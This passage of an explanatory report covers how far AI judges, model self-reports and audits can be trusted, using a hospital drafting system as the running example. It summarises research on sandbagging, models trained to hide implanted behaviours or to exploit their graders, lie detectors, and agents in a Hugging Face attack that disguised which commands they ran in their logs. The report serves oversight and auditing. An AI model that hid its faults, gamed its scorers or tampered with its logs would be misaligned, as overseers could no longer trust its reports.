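An AI judge is the better choice when there are too many outputs for people to read, the question is narrow enough that people can establish the right answers for a sample, and someone has measured the judge's errors on similar outputs. It also helps if the hospital can keep the same version of the judge and repeat the measurement whenever the product changes. A pharmacist who has read 300 letters will be tired and may read the next one less carefully, while the judge will apply the same instructions to all 10,000.

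The purchasing office's chatbot meets none of these conditions. It had only a few documents to read, it was asked a broad question, and nobody has tested how often it recommends bad products. A staff member could have read the file in an afternoon and would probably have noticed that the vendor had tested a different version.

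## What models report about themselves

In the hospital's file, the drafting system's claim that it never adds facts predicts its behaviour, and its claim that it is less dependable with scanned letters describes its ability. Other self-reports describe what a model did on a particular occasion, or its goals or values. Checking each kind requires different evidence.

| Kind of self-report | Example | What would verify it |
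|---|---|---|
| Prediction of behaviour | "I never add facts that are absent from the record" | A count of added facts in many drafts written from realistic records |
| Account of a past action | "I compared this draft with the medication list" | The log of what the system opened, and the draft itself |
| Statement of ability | "I am less dependable with scanned letters" | Scores on scanned and typed letters with known correct answers |
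| Statement of goals or values | "My priority is patient safety" | Behaviour in situations where a different goal would lead to a different result |

A model's account of its past actions is usually the easiest self-report to check, provided somebody kept the records. If the model claims to have opened a medication list, its log will show whether it did. Checking a claim about its abilities requires a test with known answers. A high score on scanned letters shows that the model can read them, but a low score could mean either that it can't or that it held back, which researchers call sandbagging.

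A model's reports about its goals are the hardest to check. A drafting system that aimed to write complete letters and one that aimed only to please its graders would write the same letter whenever the graders checked for completeness. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) similarly points out that different beliefs can produce identical outputs. To tell the drafting system's two possible goals apart, a tester would need situations in which they lead to different letters, and perhaps evidence about the model's training or internal workings.

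### Predictions compared with behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well models predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations. Four measured how often a model gave in to a user who wrongly insisted on another answer, discriminated between applicants, lied under pressure, or picked an answer it believed was wrong because that answer earned more points. Another four gave the model a longer task or scenario and measured how often it used a forbidden tool, broke an airline's rules for a persistent customer, transferred that customer to a human, or resorted to acts such as blackmail. The ninth measured knowledge, so the model's predictions there were about its ability.

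The twelve model entries came from six companies. Six were small or medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off.

In the test of giving in, a model first answered 20 questions in each of several academic subjects. A user then insisted that a different option was correct, and Blandfort and Pawar recorded the share of correct answers the model abandoned. Separately, they described the situation to the model and asked in how many of 100 such cases it would give in. They then correlated the predicted and measured rates across subjects. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with behaviour, and 0 would mean that they did not help identify the subjects in which the model gave in more often.

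Across all nine evaluations, the average correlation was +0.04. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject. Showing a model the exact questions from the test raised the average to +0.24, but asking the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" produced an average at least as high.

| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
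|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 |

The gap between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be chance.

### What the control questions rule out

A prediction about a model can be right without drawing on any knowledge of that model, just as a stranger could predict, probably correctly, that someone will be more nervous before an exam than before breakfast. If models knew about themselves in particular, their answers about themselves should have been more accurate than their answers about AI agents in general. Without the right-hand column, +0.24 would look like modest self-knowledge.

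Blandfort and Pawar looked for this advantage in several other ways. When a model saw its own measured results from other situations, its predictions reached +0.19, but a different model that saw the same results reached +0.28. Each model's answers fitted its own behaviour at +0.27 and other models' behaviour at +0.25. The best predictor was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which reached +0.53 without asking the model any questions.

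These controls can reveal self-knowledge only where models differ from one another. In the knowledge test, most models did poorly on the same subjects, and only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model, so even a model with perfect self-knowledge could hardly have beaten a general forecast. The model-specific share was also low, at about 10%, in the test of whether models choose wrong answers that earn more points. A tie between the two kinds of question on these evaluations is therefore weak evidence that models lack self-knowledge.

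The share was much higher in the airline evaluations, reaching about 97%, yet direct self-reports correlated with behaviour at only +0.01 for rule-breaking and +0.08 for passing the customer on. Even when shown the test items, a model saw only the start of a long conversation, so it may have failed because the conversation was hard to forecast. The discrimination evaluation is a fairer test because much of the variation was specific to the model and each case was a single decision that the model could see in full. Answers to questions about the model itself and about AI agents in general both correlated with behaviour at +0.26.

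The models showed slight signs of self-knowledge. Their predictions from the exact items added a little to what the other models' behaviour already showed, mainly on discrimination and on giving in. Blandfort and Pawar caution that a model could do this by reading the questions well, without any special knowledge of itself. They also found no significant gain from the more capable models, although their data could not rule out a small one.

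The hospital can run the same control in a few minutes by asking another company's model which letters an AI drafting system is likely to get wrong. If that model's answer also includes scanned letters, the drafting system's remark may still be true, but it isn't evidence that the system has any information about its own work.

Models were biased in their own favour when asked about themselves. Given only a description, they underestimated the measured rates by 19 percentage points on average, and by 42 points for using forbidden tools. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates about 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, and on the knowledge test they predicted higher scores for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it needs to be confirmed on new data.

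The scoring also leaves out some correct denials. GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool in any of the situations tested, so a prediction of 0% would have been right, but the scoring had to exclude it because there was no variation to predict. Denials are still poor evidence, because models that did use forbidden tools denied it almost as uniformly.

Testing a model is not always better than asking it. Blandfort and Pawar had a model write new scenarios from the same descriptions, then measured how the target models behaved in them. The results predicted behaviour on the real evaluation at only +0.14, though the figure was +0.56 for blackmail and similar acts. If the hospital tests the system on invented patients, it may learn little about how the system behaves with real ones.

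### Training models to report what they have learned

Those results concern models as their makers released them. Researchers have also tried training models to describe themselves, with better results on behaviours they had deliberately built into the models.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, each to have a known behaviour, such as introducing errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, so that every copy with the adapter attached would describe its own behaviour when asked. In a final stage, they trained the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new copy whose behaviour is unknown.

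The adapter was tested on 56 models with hidden behaviours, all trained not to confess them. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 described their behaviour correctly at least some of the time. An AI investigator with the adapter succeeded in 59% of its investigations, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. An investigation counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses was right.

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high rate of false positives, because the adapter tends to invent behaviours like those in its training data. With the adapter attached, two models that secretly underperformed on tests reported something like sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses. Similar models that did not sandbag reported it in 15.8%. A sandbagging model is therefore only about twice as likely to give such a report, so a single report would raise an estimated probability of sandbagging from 10%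 to about 19%.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) train a separate adapter for each model they audit. They record the model's internal activity as it reads its fine-tuning data and then ordinary text, and use the average difference between the two as a rough signature of what it learned. The adapter keeps that signature active while the model answers questions about itself. A model that has learned to answer in French may start answering in French instead of describing that behaviour if it is pushed too far in this direction, so a second part of the training keeps it describing the behaviour in English.

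The researchers compared the two methods on seven models with implanted behaviours and one control with nothing hidden. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers described the right behaviour. For the control, the right behaviour was a harmless tendency to give thorough answers.

| Result, averaged over the eight models | New method | Introspection adapter |
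|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one correct answer | 66% | 39% |
| Responses that describe a wrong behaviour | 29% | 59% |

The new method detected all seven implanted behaviours. The introspection adapter worked very well on some models and not at all on others. On every question, it detected one model's habit of inserting French phrases, but it never detected a habit of switching entirely to French. At least 99% of its responses about the switching habit confidently described some other behaviour. An auditor who repeated the questions would have received consistent wrong answers, which could have made them seem reliable.

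Even with the new method, five answers to one question contain about 1.5 wrong behaviours on average. The researchers knew which answer to count as correct, but an auditor would have to investigate every answer. The researchers also used an LLM to judge which responses were correct. When independent raters checked a sample, the introspection adapter still produced more wrong descriptions, but only 1.3 to 1.7 times as many.

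There is good evidence that the reports come from the model and not just from the data used to build the adapter. Kutsyk and Zieliński saved several versions of the French-switching model during its training and made an adapter for each from the same data. At most 8% of questions got a correct answer when the model had barely learned the behaviour, compared with more than half once it had learned to switch.

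### Training models to confess

Both kinds of adapter are for describing general tendencies. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents a way to get better accounts of a single past action. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate "confession" after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, another model scored the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault never reduced the score for the main answer.

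In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't do this, but still wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence. In its confession, the model acknowledged that the counts were wrong, which anyone could check by counting the words.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Readers need to know how often it misbehaved to work out what share of its misbehaviour it failed to confess. That share would be about 9% if it misbehaved in half of all cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. The true share may be closer to 9%, since the tests were meant to cause misbehaviour.

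In another experiment, OpenAI scored both the main answers and the confessions with a weaker model that was easy to fool. The model being trained learned to exploit this in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it reported nearly every failure to comply. This suggests that honest confessions were easier to produce than convincing false ones, which is the assumption behind the method. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and did not train at large scale.

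According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model failed to detect its own mistake. That eases concern about deception, but it is less reassuring for the hospital, because a system that overlooks a blood thinner on page 40 of a record probably won't detect the omission and so won't report it.

### Why success on implanted behaviours may not carry over

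An implanted behaviour is usually distinctive and simple enough to describe in a sentence, but the faults that matter to a deployer may be neither. Nobody taught the drafting system to miss medicines in long records, so there may be no learned habit for an adapter to describe. Blandfort and Pawar suggest a related reason, which is that the computation behind a single answer contains the properties of that answer but not a rate across hundreds of situations.

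Models may also be less likely to report older behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues introduced each of two hidden behaviours either before or after training an adapter. The models reported the behaviours in 22% and 26% of responses when they were introduced afterwards, but in 8% and 10% when the adapter learned from a model that already had them. A fault that a product inherited from its underlying model would be more like the second case.

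A more complicated hidden goal was also harder to uncover. Researchers had trained one model to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and it had learned 52 behaviours for doing so. With the adapter, the model admitted to 16 of them, up from two, but it never mentioned the goal they all served. Someone reading those admissions would have learned about some odd habits but might not have guessed their purpose.

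How a model is fine-tuned can also determine the result. When Kutsyk and Zieliński changed only the technical settings of the fine-tuning, the introspection adapter's hit rate for the habit of inserting French phrases fell from 100% to 10%. Their own method held up much better, but they tested it only on models that had learned from example answers. Nobody has shown that it works on bad habits that models pick up through trial and reward. The method also needs data similar to the model's fine-tuning data, which the vendor has but the hospital doesn't.

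Blandfort and Pawar trained each of four models on a record of its own behaviour. The training improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour the models were predicting, so each model was then partly describing how it used to behave.

### Lie detectors and false confessions

If a model denies having a fault, an auditor wants to know whether it is lying. Cooney and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, tested four ways to find out. In one, a second model reads the transcript, including the reasoning the first model wrote before answering. In two others, the researchers look for patterns in the model's internal activity, in one case just after someone has asked the model whether it lied. In the fourth, they ask the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and look for differences in how it answers after a lie.

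To test a lie detector, researchers need a model that believes the opposite of what it says. A model trained to deny a behaviour may have learned only to produce the denial, without holding any belief about whether it is true. One research team found limited evidence of such beliefs in seven families of existing test models, so it trained 13 new models and kept only the examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. In one example, a model reasons that it knows the user is a woman, then tells her that it has no information about her gender.

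| Detector | Accuracy when instructions told the model to lie | Accuracy when training had taught it to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity during the answer | 85% | 52% |
| Internal activity after "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

These figures are medians that give lies and honest answers equal weight, so guessing would score 50%. Reading the written reasoning scored highest on the models trained to lie, at 82%. But that method had an advantage because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

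Cooney and colleagues think an honest model can probably have a bad goal without being aware enough of it to report it. Even a perfect lie detector would pass that model's false denial.

They also found that models sometimes confess to things that aren't true. The ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on four of 22 yes-or-no questions about its objectives and training. It said that it had a hidden objective, but answered no when asked about a "secret" one. On 11 questions about sandbagging, it gave three false confessions and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave six, while three models from Google and OpenAI gave none. On questions about four behaviours that it had never learned, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models.

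A version of Llama 3.3 70B with the hidden goal of exploiting its scoring system also answered the same 22 questions. For 11 of them, the true answer was yes for this version and no for the ordinary one. The version with the goal said yes to three of these, and the ordinary version said yes to four. The denials are not surprising, because developers had trained the version with the goal to conceal it. But anyone who treated a yes as a sign of a hidden goal would have suspected the ordinary version slightly more often.

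### An admission can direct a search

Treating a statement as testimony means believing it because of who made it, which assumes that the speaker knows the facts and is reporting them truthfully. Blandfort and Pawar's results cast doubt on the first assumption for a model's predictions about itself, and the model's bias in its own favour casts doubt on the second. Auditors can still treat a self-report as a lead to investigate without assuming either.

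The arithmetic for a model's admission is the same as for a vendor's. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain fault. The false-confession rates below are roughly those of Qwen and Llama, but the rates of true admission are invented.

| Models with the fault that admit it | Models without it that confess anyway | Chance of the fault after an admission | Chance of the fault after a denial |
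|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 69% | 5% |
| 50% | 20% | 22% | 6% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 18% | 10% |

An admission can be strong or fairly weak evidence of a fault, depending on the model. A denial is weak evidence in every row, and almost no evidence in the last, where the model has learned to conceal the fault. The auditor also can't tell from the denial which row applies.

A vendor's admissions are worth taking seriously because they could cost it sales, but that reason doesn't apply to a model. A model's admission is useful mainly because it is specific. The hospital can test the remark about scanned letters, but it can't tell from "I never add facts" which drafts to check.

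Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI researchers who compare confessions to an "anonymous tip line" on which a model can turn itself in. The comparison suits self-reports in general, because investigators look for evidence after a tip before accusing anyone, and they don't treat a lack of tips as proof that there was no crime.

The hospital could get better tips by asking for statements that are easy to check. It could have the system list every change of medicine it found in the record, with the page number and the sentence in the draft letter that mentions it, instead of asking whether the draft is complete. A pharmacist could check each entry in seconds, and an entry with no matching sentence would reveal an omission. Any change the system missed would be absent from both the list and the letter, so the pharmacist would still have to read a random sample of full records.

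## Independence of the assessor, its tools and its evidence

If the drafting system overlooks a medicine change, its own list of changes will omit it, and an outside assessor may miss it too. A firm with no financial tie to the vendor may still score the drafts with the model that wrote them, or rely on logs that the vendor could have edited.

Rules on independence mostly concern people and money. New York City, for example, has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but its definition of an independent auditor covers only those two things. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), Ghanem and Al-Bander propose three separate grades for an audit of an AI agent, each from 0 to 3. The grades cover who controls and pays the assessor, which technical components the assessor shares with the assessed system, and who could have altered the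 evidence without detection.

| Grade | Control and payment | Components shared with the assessed system | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators assess themselves | Same model version, instructions, tools and hosting | Anyone, including the system, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or provider, because the evidence is the provider's logs |
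| 2 | A separate organisation that the assessed company hires and pays | Different vendor, model family and tools; at most a shared cloud | Only a provider that fabricates a record before logging it |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the assessor, which has enforceable access | No shared AI model, or fixed checks that anyone can rerun, with a separate route to the data | Only someone who defeats the protected hardware that made the record |

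If a vendor won't name the model behind its judge, the components grade cannot exceed 1. A person who redoes a check by hand shares no software with the system, so that check gets a 3.

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades for the independence of the assessor, its tools and its evidence. An audit by a regulator's own auditor would therefore get 0 if the auditor ran the assessed company's model on the company's account of events. Ghanem and Al-Bander justify this weakest-link rule by imagining a company that wants a favourable report it doesn't deserve. The company could get one through a compliant auditor, an auditor with the same blind spots as its system, or doctored evidence, even if the audit were strong in the other two areas.

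The outside audit in the hospital's file gets a 2 for control, because the vendor paid a separate firm. If people rescored the 200 drafts by hand, it gets a 3 for components. But the drafts came from the vendor's own files, so the evidence grade, and therefore the overall grade, is at most 1. Letting the auditors collect the drafts themselves might raise the overall grade, but hiring a more independent firm would not.

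### Why two assessors can miss the same faults

Suppose two assessors each miss 20% of faulty drafts. If their misses are independent, both miss the same draft 4% of the time, which is 20% of 20%. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, that figure is 12%. The general formula is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_A\,p_B + r\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)},$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two miss rates and $r$ is the correlation. The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. With both rates at 0.2, the square root is 0.16, so the total is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 0.12.

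In this example, two assessors each catch 80 out of 100 faulty drafts, so the first misses 20. The second would catch 16 of those 20 if its errors were independent of the first's, but it catches only eight because their errors are correlated. Testing the assessors separately would not reveal the difference, since each catches 80 drafts either way.

To measure how much two judges' errors overlap, the hospital would have to run both judges on the same drafts. In an earlier example, its judge flagged 60 of 100 drafts with known omissions. If a second judge also flags 60, both would miss about 16 of the same drafts if their errors were independent. If they both miss 30 instead, the correlation between their errors is (0.30 − 0.16)/0.24, or about 0.58, and the second judge has caught only ten of the 40 drafts that the first one missed.

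Assessors can miss the same faults because they share components. For example, a hidden instruction that works on the drafting system may also work on a judge from the same model family. But assessors that share nothing can also miss the same faults. In a 1986 experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander describe, Knight and Leveson examined 27 versions of a program that people had written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some cases are simply hard, and two unrelated models and a pharmacist could all misread a drug name in a smudged scan.

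### How much nine judges are worth

A vendor might try to solve this problem with a panel of judges from several companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families as judges. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had already labelled every pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391.

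To see how much such a panel is worth, write each judge's error on a pair as 1 or 0, with variance $\sigma^2$. For $n$ independent judges, the average error has variance $\sigma^2/n$. If every two judges have correlation $r$, each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of judges adds $r\sigma^2$ to the sum, and

$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr].$$

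A panel of $m$ independent judges would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.18.$$

By this formula, five judges are worth about 1.95 independent ones and a hundred are worth about 2.52. As $n$ grows, the result approaches $1/r$, or about 2.56, so no number of similar judges would be worth three independent ones.

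The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while the best single judge scored 71.8%. If the judges had made their errors independently, the panel would have scored about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points, although a tester needs the right answers to know which judge is best. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes hardly helped.

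When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas they would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time if their errors had been independent. A vendor that advertises a unanimous panel should therefore also publish how often unanimous verdicts are wrong.

Using judges from different companies reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly, from an average of about 0.44 within a model family to 0.389 across families. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from rival companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456.

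Panels of people did better, with ten human labels equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, though Kohli estimated this by treating the people as interchangeable. The models Kohli tested are also no longer the newest, and classifying short sentences is different from checking a discharge letter. Where people disagreed, the judges may have shared a defensible minority view. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

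### Voting and searching are different

The effective number of judges applies when the hospital averages the judges' scores or takes a vote. If one flag is enough to send a draft to a pharmacist, the hospital needs to know how often all the judges miss the same fault, which can't be worked out from the correlation between pairs of judges alone.

Suppose that each assessor misses 10% of faults and that the correlation between their misses is about 0.44. There may be some faults that every assessor misses, with the rest equally easy to find, or faults may range gradually from easy to hard. Results from two assessors can't distinguish these possibilities, so a third assessor is needed. Taiko Toeda made this argument in a comment on the grading protocol, and Ghanem and Al-Bander added it to their paper.

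| Number of assessors | All miss, if some faults defeat everyone | All miss, if difficulty varies gradually |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| 9 | 4.6% | 0.9% |

A third assessor is almost useless in the first case, but in the second, nine assessors miss less than a fifth as many faults as two do.

Kohli's data allow a rough check of the two possibilities. The nine judges were wrong on 32% of pairs on average, and all nine were wrong on 5.1%. Given that error rate and the correlation between judges, all nine would be wrong on about 16% of pairs under the first possibility and about 5% under the second, gradual difficulty, which fits much better, at least for this task. Two judges would both be wrong on about 19% of pairs, so adding the other seven made unanimous errors less common, even though it barely improved the vote.

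Extra judges may be worth using to search for omissions, but each one also raises false alarms that a pharmacist has to read. The hospital could run three or more judges on its drafts with known omissions and count the omissions each additional judge finds.

### Where the weakest-link rule may be too harsh

Taking the lowest grade ignores how strong the other two are. Ghanem and Al-Bander test their rule on a hypothetical AI agent that matches invoices to purchase orders. They calculate the chance that an audit reports a fault the agent missed by multiplying the chance that the assessor catches the fault by the chance that it reports what it caught. If the fault would not appear in the records, the chance that the audit reports it is zero.

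| Grade | Chance of reporting a caught fault (control) | Chance of catching a fault the agent missed (components) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9.9% |
| 1 | 60% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 90% | 50.9% |
| 3 | 100% | 85.9% |

An internal audit team that uses other vendors' models, adds fixed checks and works from records protected by secure hardware would get grades of 1, 3 and 3, and an overall grade of 1. An outside firm with a 2 in all three areas would get an overall grade of 2. But of the faults each is worst at finding, the internal team would report about 52% (60% of 85.9%) and the outside firm about 46% (90% of 50.9%). By this measure, the rule ranks the two audits in the wrong order.

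However, the internal team's lead is fragile. Averaged over the four types of fault in the example, the outside firm does slightly better, at 56.9% against 55.8%. The outside firm would also lead in the worst case if the internal team reported less than about 53% of what it caught, instead of the assumed 60%. The 85.9% figure also depends on the assumption that combining several vendors' models makes shared misses rare. If the models do no better than at grade 2, and the fixed checks find only the faults they were written for, the internal team's worst case falls to 30.6%. The example therefore shows that the rule can be too harsh, but it doesn't show that this is usually the case.

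A weak evidence grade is more serious. Suppose a regulator appoints an auditor that shares nothing with the agent but has only the provider's ordinary logs. The overall grade is again 1, yet this audit could never detect that an operator had rewritten the logs. Readers therefore need all three grades, and Ghanem and Al-Bander want every report to publish them. Averaging the grades would be worse than taking the lowest. When Ghanem and Al-Bander compared all 64 combinations with the model's worst-case results, the average overstated the assurance in 92% of cases, while the lowest grade overstated it in 27%.

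The percentages in the table rest on values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not on an experiment with real audits, and they say which results depend on those values. An internal team that uses the agent's own model family and ordinary logs reports 5.9% of the faults those logs can show, but this figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% under other plausible values. That team's failure to detect rewritten logs depends only on the assumption that ordinary logs cannot show the rewriting.

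The figures assumed for the grades may overstate how much independence a different vendor's model adds. They imply a correlation of about 0.68 between an agent and an assessor at components grade 1, and 0.43 at grade 2. Kohli's same-family judges, roughly a grade 1 case, had a correlation of only 0.44. The comparison is loose because the tasks and error rates differ.

Toeda replicated the calculations from the published code. His comment was still a draft when Ghanem and Al-Bander responded to it. Such a replication can confirm the arithmetic but not the chosen values. To check those values, somebody would have to plant known faults in real agents and count how many each kind of assessor finds, as Ghanem and Al-Bander propose.

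The argument for the rule also applies only to favourable reports. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the Hugging Face attack, would get an overall grade of 0 or 1 because OpenAI supplied the records and METR delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. But OpenAI had little reason to want a false account of its agents attacking another company, so the low grade is a reason to doubt the report's reassurances more than its criticisms.

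### Records that nobody can quietly change

Whoever runs the server can edit an ordinary log. To make edits detectable, the provider can compute a digital fingerprint of each record as the system works, combine the fingerprints into a single value, and send that value to an outside witness. If anyone later changes a record, its fingerprint changes and the combined value no longer matches the witness's copy. The auditor can check for a mismatch without trusting the provider. Evidence grade 2 mainly requires that edits be detectable in this way, and it also requires signatures that tie each action to a particular agent.

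A provider could still write a false record and fingerprint it. For grade 3, the system runs inside protected hardware, which issues a signed statement of what code is running. The auditor can then confirm that this code produced the record. The hardware may have flaws, and knowing which code ran does not show that it behaved well.

The assessed system may also tamper with its own records. Evidence grade 1 is based on the assumption that the system, at least, can't alter the provider's logs. But in the Hugging Face incident, agents found ways to make it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts it examined contained such substitutions. Those it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but because of them an auditor can't assume that a provider's log qualifies for grade 1.

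An unaltered record may also be incomplete. Joel Hillier applied the grading protocol to the records of Certisyn, a company that provides verification infrastructure. Its software had read 3,413 public web addresses 4,734 times. He excluded 82 addresses because the software might not have read the whole page, and in 74 of those cases it had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The fingerprint of a cut-off page can be correct, but it covers only the part the software read.

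The hospital could have the same problem. If the drafting system reads only the first 30 pages of a record, the log of what it read will omit any blood thinner first mentioned on page 40, however well the log is protected.

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to come with a statement of its scope, giving the population the record came from, whether the observation finished, and what was left out and why. Without this statement, a record supports conclusions only about the part that somebody observed. They keep the statement separate from the evidence grade because a record's completeness does not show whether it is genuine. The hospital should ask how many drafts there were in total, how the vendor chose the 200 in the outside audit, and which ones it excluded.

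### Who pays the assessor

The vendor paid for the outside audit in the hospital's file. The auditors may have done honest work, but they probably hope the vendor will hire them again. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), Koivula and Tlaie point out that many AI assessors are small, so one company's contracts can matter a great deal to them. They cite research on financial auditing that finds such incentives systematically bias results in management's favour, even without fraud. Their best-known example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud.

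Assessors can have financial ties to AI companies beyond contracts. They often recruit from these companies, and a former employee may still hold shares that can't be sold yet. Other staff may hope to work for a company they are assessing. A buyer who asks only who paid for the report would miss both ties.

METR took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face attack, as is its standard policy. It did accept free model credits from OpenAI, which it values at about $400,000. The credits weren't income, but METR could not have analysed so much material in the time it had without AI assistance.

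Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked METR to investigate, so the assessed company still chose its assessor and could choose a different one next time. METR acknowledges in a footnote that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its main conclusions. Readers can't tell how much this pressure changed the wording, though most assessors disclose less.

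The grading protocol has no clear place for METR's arrangement, because METR was neither a firm that the assessed company hired and paid (grade 2) nor an assessor that a third party appointed and paid (grade 3). The control grade combines appointment, payment and the right of access, and refusing payment changes only one of these.

METR is funded mainly by donations and does not accept them from employees of frontier AI companies. Donations can be unpredictable, and donors have interests too. An organisation whose mission is to warn the public about dangerous AI might be more inclined to find danger than a paid auditor that wants the developer's business. Because these potential biases run in opposite directions, it can be useful to have a report from each.

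### Pooled and public funding

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund, financed mostly by the large AI companies, that would choose and pay assessors. Each AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would be about $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to the average audit fees of large American companies. They model the fund on Germany's technical inspection associations, the TÜVs. After a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers.

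If companies paid for assessments through a shared fund, an assessor that criticised one company would not depend on that company for its next contract. But the money would still come from the companies, and if contributions were voluntary, an unhappy company could stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund and an independent non-profit to run it. They expect this structure to help with competition law, which can be an obstacle when rivals pool resources. The independence of the assessments would depend heavily on who appoints the non-profit's board.

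The fund would also have to decide which assessors qualify and which methods they may use. Koivula and Tlaie suggest rotating assessors after a set period, as Britain requires for auditors of listed companies. Rotation limits how close assessors get to the companies they assess, but each new assessor has to learn a complicated system. The assessors would still need access to the companies' models, which a fund cannot provide by itself.

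Public money already supports some of this work. METR lists the AI Security Institute among its supporters and has a small contract with the European AI Office. But a government can have its own stake in the result, such as when it is promoting its AI industry or has already bought the system.

Even assessors approved by a public authority can still have a conflict of interest. The EU's AI Act requires some systems to be assessed by a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has authorised to check products. Ghanem and Al-Bander give notified bodies a 3 for control, which seems generous because the provider can usually choose its notified body and pays its fees. They also concede that assessors with a genuine 3 "barely exist".

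Buyers, rather than the vendor, could pay for an assessment. Ten hospitals considering the same drafting system could share the cost of a test, choose the assessor together and supply drafts based on their own patients' records. The vendor would then control neither the payment nor the evidence. But if the hospitals published the results, others could use them for free, so each hospital would have a reason to wait for somebody else to pay.

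## How far an outside audit depends on the developer's word

Hospitals that pay for their own test of an AI system can supply their own patients' records, but some facts about the system are available only inside the company that built it. An auditor can't tell from a model's answers whether the developer ran an evaluation ten times and kept the best result, or whether it has another version with fewer safeguards. To find out, the auditor has to inspect the company's records or ask its staff. An answer from staff is still the developer's own statement, even when it appears in a third-party report.

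Readers can often identify statements that rest on the developer's word by their wording. "We reran the tests" describes the auditor's own work, while "the company stated", "the company attested" and "our understanding is" usually introduce something the auditor heard from the developer. "Safeguards were active during testing" is harder to classify because it omits who checked. The auditor did not investigate questions that were out of scope, even if the report mentions the developer's answers to them. The reader can then ask whether the main conclusion would still hold if any of the developer's statements were false.

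Some assessors also disclose whether the developer took part. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* marks its evaluations of GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships, and its evaluation of models from DeepSeek and Qwen as having "no company involvement". Evaluators who work without the developer have fewer of its statements to rely on, but they probably also see less.

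### Four levels of assurance

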